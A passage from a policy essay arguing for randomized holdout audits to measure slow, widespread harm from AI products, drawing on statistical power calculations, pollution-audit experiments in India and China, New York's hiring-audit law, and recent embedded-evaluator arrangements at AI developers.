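where *p₁* is the rate of the injury without the feature and *p₂* the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The 0.84 gives the audit an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call its *power*. If the feature raises the rate from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, the formula gives about 163,000 people in each group.

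In groups of that size, the auditor expects 1,630 diagnoses without the feature and 1,793 with it. Chance typically moves the difference by about 58 cases in either direction, so she treats a difference of more than 114 cases (1.96 × 58) as real. If the true effect is 163 cases, she will see a difference of more than 114 about four times in five.

| Rate with the feature (1.0% without) | Relative risk | People needed in each group | Extra cases among 800 million users |
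|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2 | 2,300 | 8 million |
| 1.5% | 1.5 | 7,700 | 4 million |
| 1.1% | 1.1 | 163,000 | 800,000 |
| 1.01% | 1.01 | 15.6 million | 80,000 |

No plaintiff could run the experiment in the third row, because she would need 326,000 people and control over which version of the product each of them used. A company with 800 million users would need only about one in 2,500 of them. If it compared a holdout group with all its other users, the holdout group would need only about 78,000 people, or one in 10,000.

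The assistant that raised fraud losses from 20 to 21 per cent would be easier to catch, because fraud was already common. A trial of 1,000 people would probably miss the effect, but a trial with groups of about 26,000 would detect it four times out of five. The developer has ten million users, which is enough for the larger trial.

The result would establish general causation and give an estimate of the total harm. It would not show which users the feature had injured.

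### What to measure, and for how long

The auditor should name the outcome before anyone sees the data. If she compares the groups on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, she has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The company could also report only the outcomes that look good. An auditor who needs to test all 20 can require stronger evidence for each, but then she needs nearly twice as many people in the groups.

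The auditor also has to wait long enough for slow effects to appear. In the APPROVe trial of Vioxx, the excess of heart attacks and strokes became statistically significant only after 18 months, so a one-year trial might have made the drug look safe. Because AI developers replace their models so often, the auditor would have to keep the same people in the holdout group through several updates and measure the feature's effect across all of them. During that time, some people in the holdout group will get a similar feature from another company. If a fifth of them do, the measured difference shrinks from 0.1 to 0.08 percentage points, and the auditor needs about 255,000 people in each group instead of 163,000.

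Some effects pass from one person to another. A teenager without the feature may still feel worse because of what it does to her friends, so comparing individuals would understate the harm. The developer could instead withhold the feature from whole schools, but pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other, so each extra pupil adds less information. With 500 pupils per school and a modest correlation of 0.01 between them, the audit needs about six times as many people (1 + 499 × 0.01), or nearly a million in each group. Only the largest platforms could provide that many.

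A holdout group cannot reveal a harm that reaches everyone. If an assistant made newspapers less accurate, people with and without the assistant would read the same newspapers, so an auditor comparing the two groups would find no difference.

### Auditors whom the polluter pays

The company controls the product, the list of users and often the auditor's fee. An experiment with factories in Gujarat, India, shows how much the fee can matter.

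Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which visits three times a year to measure emissions. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. An auditor could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for a false report. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. According to Duflo and colleagues' research summary, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors had probably not taken all the readings.

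The researchers and the state regulator changed the audit system for 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random. The regulator randomly assigned each one an auditor, who was paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some of them also audited plants under the old system during the same months, and their reports there were still less accurate, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than the honesty of particular auditors.

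The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 per cent according to the summary. The dirtiest plants cut the most. They had the most to fear from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, the regulator's main priority, so plants evidently cut the pollution they expected to be penalized for.

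Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. Because the researchers introduced all the changes together, they could not tell whether random assignment, the common fund, the repeat visits or the bonus mattered most. The result also depended on a regulator willing to punish violations. An accurate report on an AI assistant would have less effect if nobody could impose a penalty based on it.

### Monitors with something else to sell

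The party under scrutiny can influence a monitor that someone else appoints and pays, as China's air quality monitoring shows. City governments used to run the country's monitoring stations, and officials' careers depended partly on the readings. Some officials sprayed water near the sensors, and others in Xi'an stuffed cotton into them. In 2016 the central government handed almost 1,500 stations to six private companies that it selected and paid.

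*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities responded by buying other things from the company that ran their stations. The chance that a city had such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5 per cent. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough for promotion. After a city signed a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no change. The researchers estimate that the contracts cancelled between 65 and 130 per cent of the improvement the reform had brought in these cities.

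Satellite readings are less precise than ground readings, and nobody recorded a city asking for a favour. But officials also behaved as if the pressure had eased. After the contracts, enforcement actions over air pollution fell for companies within 15 kilometres of a station, relative to companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Enforcement over noise and water did not change in the same way.

A common fund therefore protects an auditor's independence only if the audited company cannot pay the auditor in another way. A rule against other business would help, though Fisman and colleagues speculate that it might have discouraged companies from bidding to run the stations. The same trade-off would arise with AI, because many firms that know enough to audit a model also earn money by helping customers use one.

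Companies can also cheat without the auditor's help. Volkswagen's cars lowered their emissions when they detected a test, and a developer could similarly give the users in an audit a more cautious version of its assistant. The auditor would need to confirm that these users had the same version as everyone else, perhaps through unannounced checks like those in Gujarat.

### New York's audits of hiring software

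A rejected job applicant can't tell whether the software that ranked her was biased or whether she would have lost to another candidate anyway, but an auditor can compare the results of thousands of applicants. If the software passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, women pass at 70 per cent of the men's rate. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign of discrimination.

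New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have their hiring software independently audited each year for race and gender bias and to publish the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires.

Most of the other employers may not have broken the law. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law or doesn't use such software. The researchers also suspected that employers published favourable audits and withheld the others. A bad result could help rejected applicants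 to sue, which is an example of Wagner's "penalty for knowledge", so a lawyer might advise a client that breaking the audit law was safer than complying with it.

The city has done little to change that calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how it handled complaints and checked on employers. An audit requirement will work only if employers lose more by skipping an audit than by getting a bad result.

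### Who can examine AI systems now

The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closest to covering diffuse harm. Its strictest rules require online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services create *systemic risks*, which include damage to public health, elections and users' mental well-being. An independent auditor then checks whether the company has met its duties and gives a positive or negative opinion. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data through a national regulator.

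These duties fall short of a holdout audit. The auditor assesses whether the company followed the rules, and can give a positive opinion without measuring how many people the service harmed. The company chooses and pays the auditor, as in Gujarat before the reform. The Act bars the auditor from selling the company other services for a year before and after the audit, which addresses the problem seen in China. Researchers can ask for data the company already has, but they cannot order the company to withhold a feature from anyone. These rules cover a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or a search engine.

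AI developers have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had started to give METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, and METR may comment publicly on whether the redactions are justified.

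In the first major result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the full report, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, then asked to see the report in confidence by 11 December.

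OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the scheme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, makes the same criticism, but points out that OpenAI admitted evaluators voluntarily.

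OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a slow harm, because users can't protect themselves from a harm they don't know about.

None of the announced work inside either company measures slow effects on the population. OpenAI's assessors will examine its safeguards, its monitoring and whether its models behave as intended. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside tests of its earlier model GPT-5 included deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. The closest work is a six-week pilot, described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which Transluce will review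 how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation and other behaviour. But even a good test of whether a model manipulates people in conversation would not show how many users lost money as a result.

| Arrangement | What the auditor examines | Who controls publication | Does it measure slow harm to many people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Whether the platform met its duties | The platform, which may remove confidential material | It requires an assessment of such risks, but not a measurement |
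| New York's Local Law 144 | Pass rates by race and gender | The employer | Yes, but only bias in hiring |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Risks from advanced models | The evaluator, subject to redactions | No |
| OpenAI's pilot | Model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring | The assessor, subject to redactions and delays | No |

Developers could use the same access for a holdout audit. An evaluator with a company laptop could check how the developer assigned users to groups and whether each group received the right version. Secrecy would be less of an obstacle than in METR's report because the main result would be two numbers, such as 1,630 and 1,793 diagnoses, which would not help a competitor build a better model.

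It is still unclear who should pay for independent evaluation. METR took no money from Anthropic for its report, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, and a charity could hardly fund years of large experiments at every developer. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each say they expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluators, and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture helps businesses deploy AI, so it has its own commercial interests in the industry. A common fund that assigned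 evaluators at random would better protect their independence if it also restricted their other business with developers.

### Objections to holdout audits

The experiment costs a large platform little, because platforms routinely test features this way, as Meta did with hidden like counts. Collecting the outcomes is more expensive. At $20 per survey, questioning 326,000 people would cost about $6.5 million. A start-up could not afford that, and if it had only 50,000 users, it could not detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent. But such a rise would add only about 50 cases. Regulators could exempt small companies and audit the developer of the underlying model, because the model's faults may recur in a thousand applications.

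Privacy is a more serious concern, since somebody has to combine a list of users with medical or bank records. A public body could do this without showing the records to the developer or any conversations to the hospital. It could receive the two lists of users, match them to diagnoses and release only the totals. American regulators already monitor medicines in a similar way. The body that matches the lists would still attract thieves, and some users would reasonably refuse to take part. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the result will apply only to people like those who agreed.

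If a feature is harmful, an audit exposes everyone outside the holdout group to it, but without the audit the company would normally expose the holdout group too. If the feature is useful, some people in the holdout group will miss out, which may seem unfair. An independent board could stop the audit early if one group did much worse, as happened in the Vioxx trial. When a feature clearly protects people, the auditor could compare two versions of it instead of withholding it. For example, nobody should withhold a crisis line from suicidal users for two years to measure its effect on deaths.

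It would be just as hard to deny someone a whole assistant for years, because they could use a competitor's. Researchers can instead pay a random group to stop using assistants, as they did with Facebook, but many people will refuse or start again. If the payment changes the behaviour of only one person in five, the difference between the groups shrinks to a fifth and the audit needs 25 times as many people. For the 1.1 per cent example, that is about four million in each group.

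Perhaps the hardest problem is deciding what to measure. A developer that knows it will pay for extra anxiety disorders has a reason to reduce them but no added reason to prevent lost skills or bad investments, and it might even accept more of those in exchange. The American air monitors had a similar effect, since pollution was lower on the days they ran. An auditor could make it harder for the company to focus only on the measured harms by secretly registering her outcomes with the regulator in advance and changing them from year to year. The company would then have to expect an audit of any outcome on a long list. But she could not choose an outcome that nobody had thought of, and a loss of skill is much harder to count than a diagnosis.

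Finally, audits might discourage companies from doing their own research. If a measured harm costs money, a company has less reason to begin or finish a study like Meta's Project Mercury. A compulsory audit would at least stop the company from avoiding the cost by measuring nothing. The regulator could assume a high figure for any company that failed to provide a usable audit, as power plants in the Acid Rain Program must report a high reading when their instruments fail. It could also promise not to base a penalty on studies that a company started voluntarily and disclosed promptly, though a company might then disclose bad news only to protect itself.

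### What to do with a measured harm

A regulator could use an audit to impose a penalty on any company whose product exceeded a limit. This is simple, but it gives a company just below the limit no reason to improve. The penalty is also hard to justify if the company could not have prevented the effect at a reasonable cost.

A *charge per unit of harm*, like a tax on pollution, avoids both problems. If an audit found that the assistant caused 100,000 extra fraud losses of $3,000 each, the developer would owe $300 million. The developer would then fix the fault if the repair cost less than the harm it prevented. In the earlier choice between two products, the company preferred Design B because none of its 30 victims could prove a case. With a charge equal to the harm, Design B would cost the company $300 million and Design A would cost $90–100 million, so it would choose A. The regulator could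 impose this charge without knowing who the 30 victims were.

Even a large audit gives an imprecise estimate of the total harm. If it measured a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent with 163,000 people in each group, the number of extra cases among 800 million users could plausibly be anywhere from about 240,000 to 1.36 million. To narrow that range to within 10 per cent of the estimate, the auditor would need about eight million people in each group.

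The regulator must also decide how to treat uncertain results. If it charges only for statistically significant harm, a company gains by spreading harm even more thinly. A feature that raised the rate from 1.0 to 1.05 per cent would injure 400,000 of 800 million users, but an audit of the same size would detect it only about 29 per cent of the time. The threshold would recreate the incentive that the more-likely-than-not rule creates in court, though at a much lower level of harm. If the regulator instead charged for every positive estimate and ignored negative ones, the maker of a harmless feature would pay, on average, for about 110,000 cases that never happened. Larger audits would reduce both errors, as would averaging several years' results, including negative ones, before charging.

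The money could go into a compensation fund. Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose such funds for claims that have little or no chance in court. The AI industry would at least partly pay for them, and they would be modelled on the schemes that protect customers when a financial firm fails. Erdélyi and Erdélyi are mainly concerned with harm that nobody could have foreseen, but a fund could also pay people who cannot prove what caused their loss.

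Nobody knows which 100,000 of the 2.1 million fraud victims lost money because of the assistant, and sharing the fund's $300 million among all of them would give each about $143 for a $3,000 loss. The fund might do more good by paying for fraud prevention, much as a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay for programmes to help young people rather than compensate each child.

A developer's incentive to fix a fault depends more on how the fund raises its money than on how it spends it. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a fund that covers the $300 million, and only one of them makes the faulty assistant. That developer pays $30 million, so it will not spend $50 million to fix the fault. If its contribution instead equals the measured harm from its own assistant, it pays the full $300 million, and the repair is worth making.
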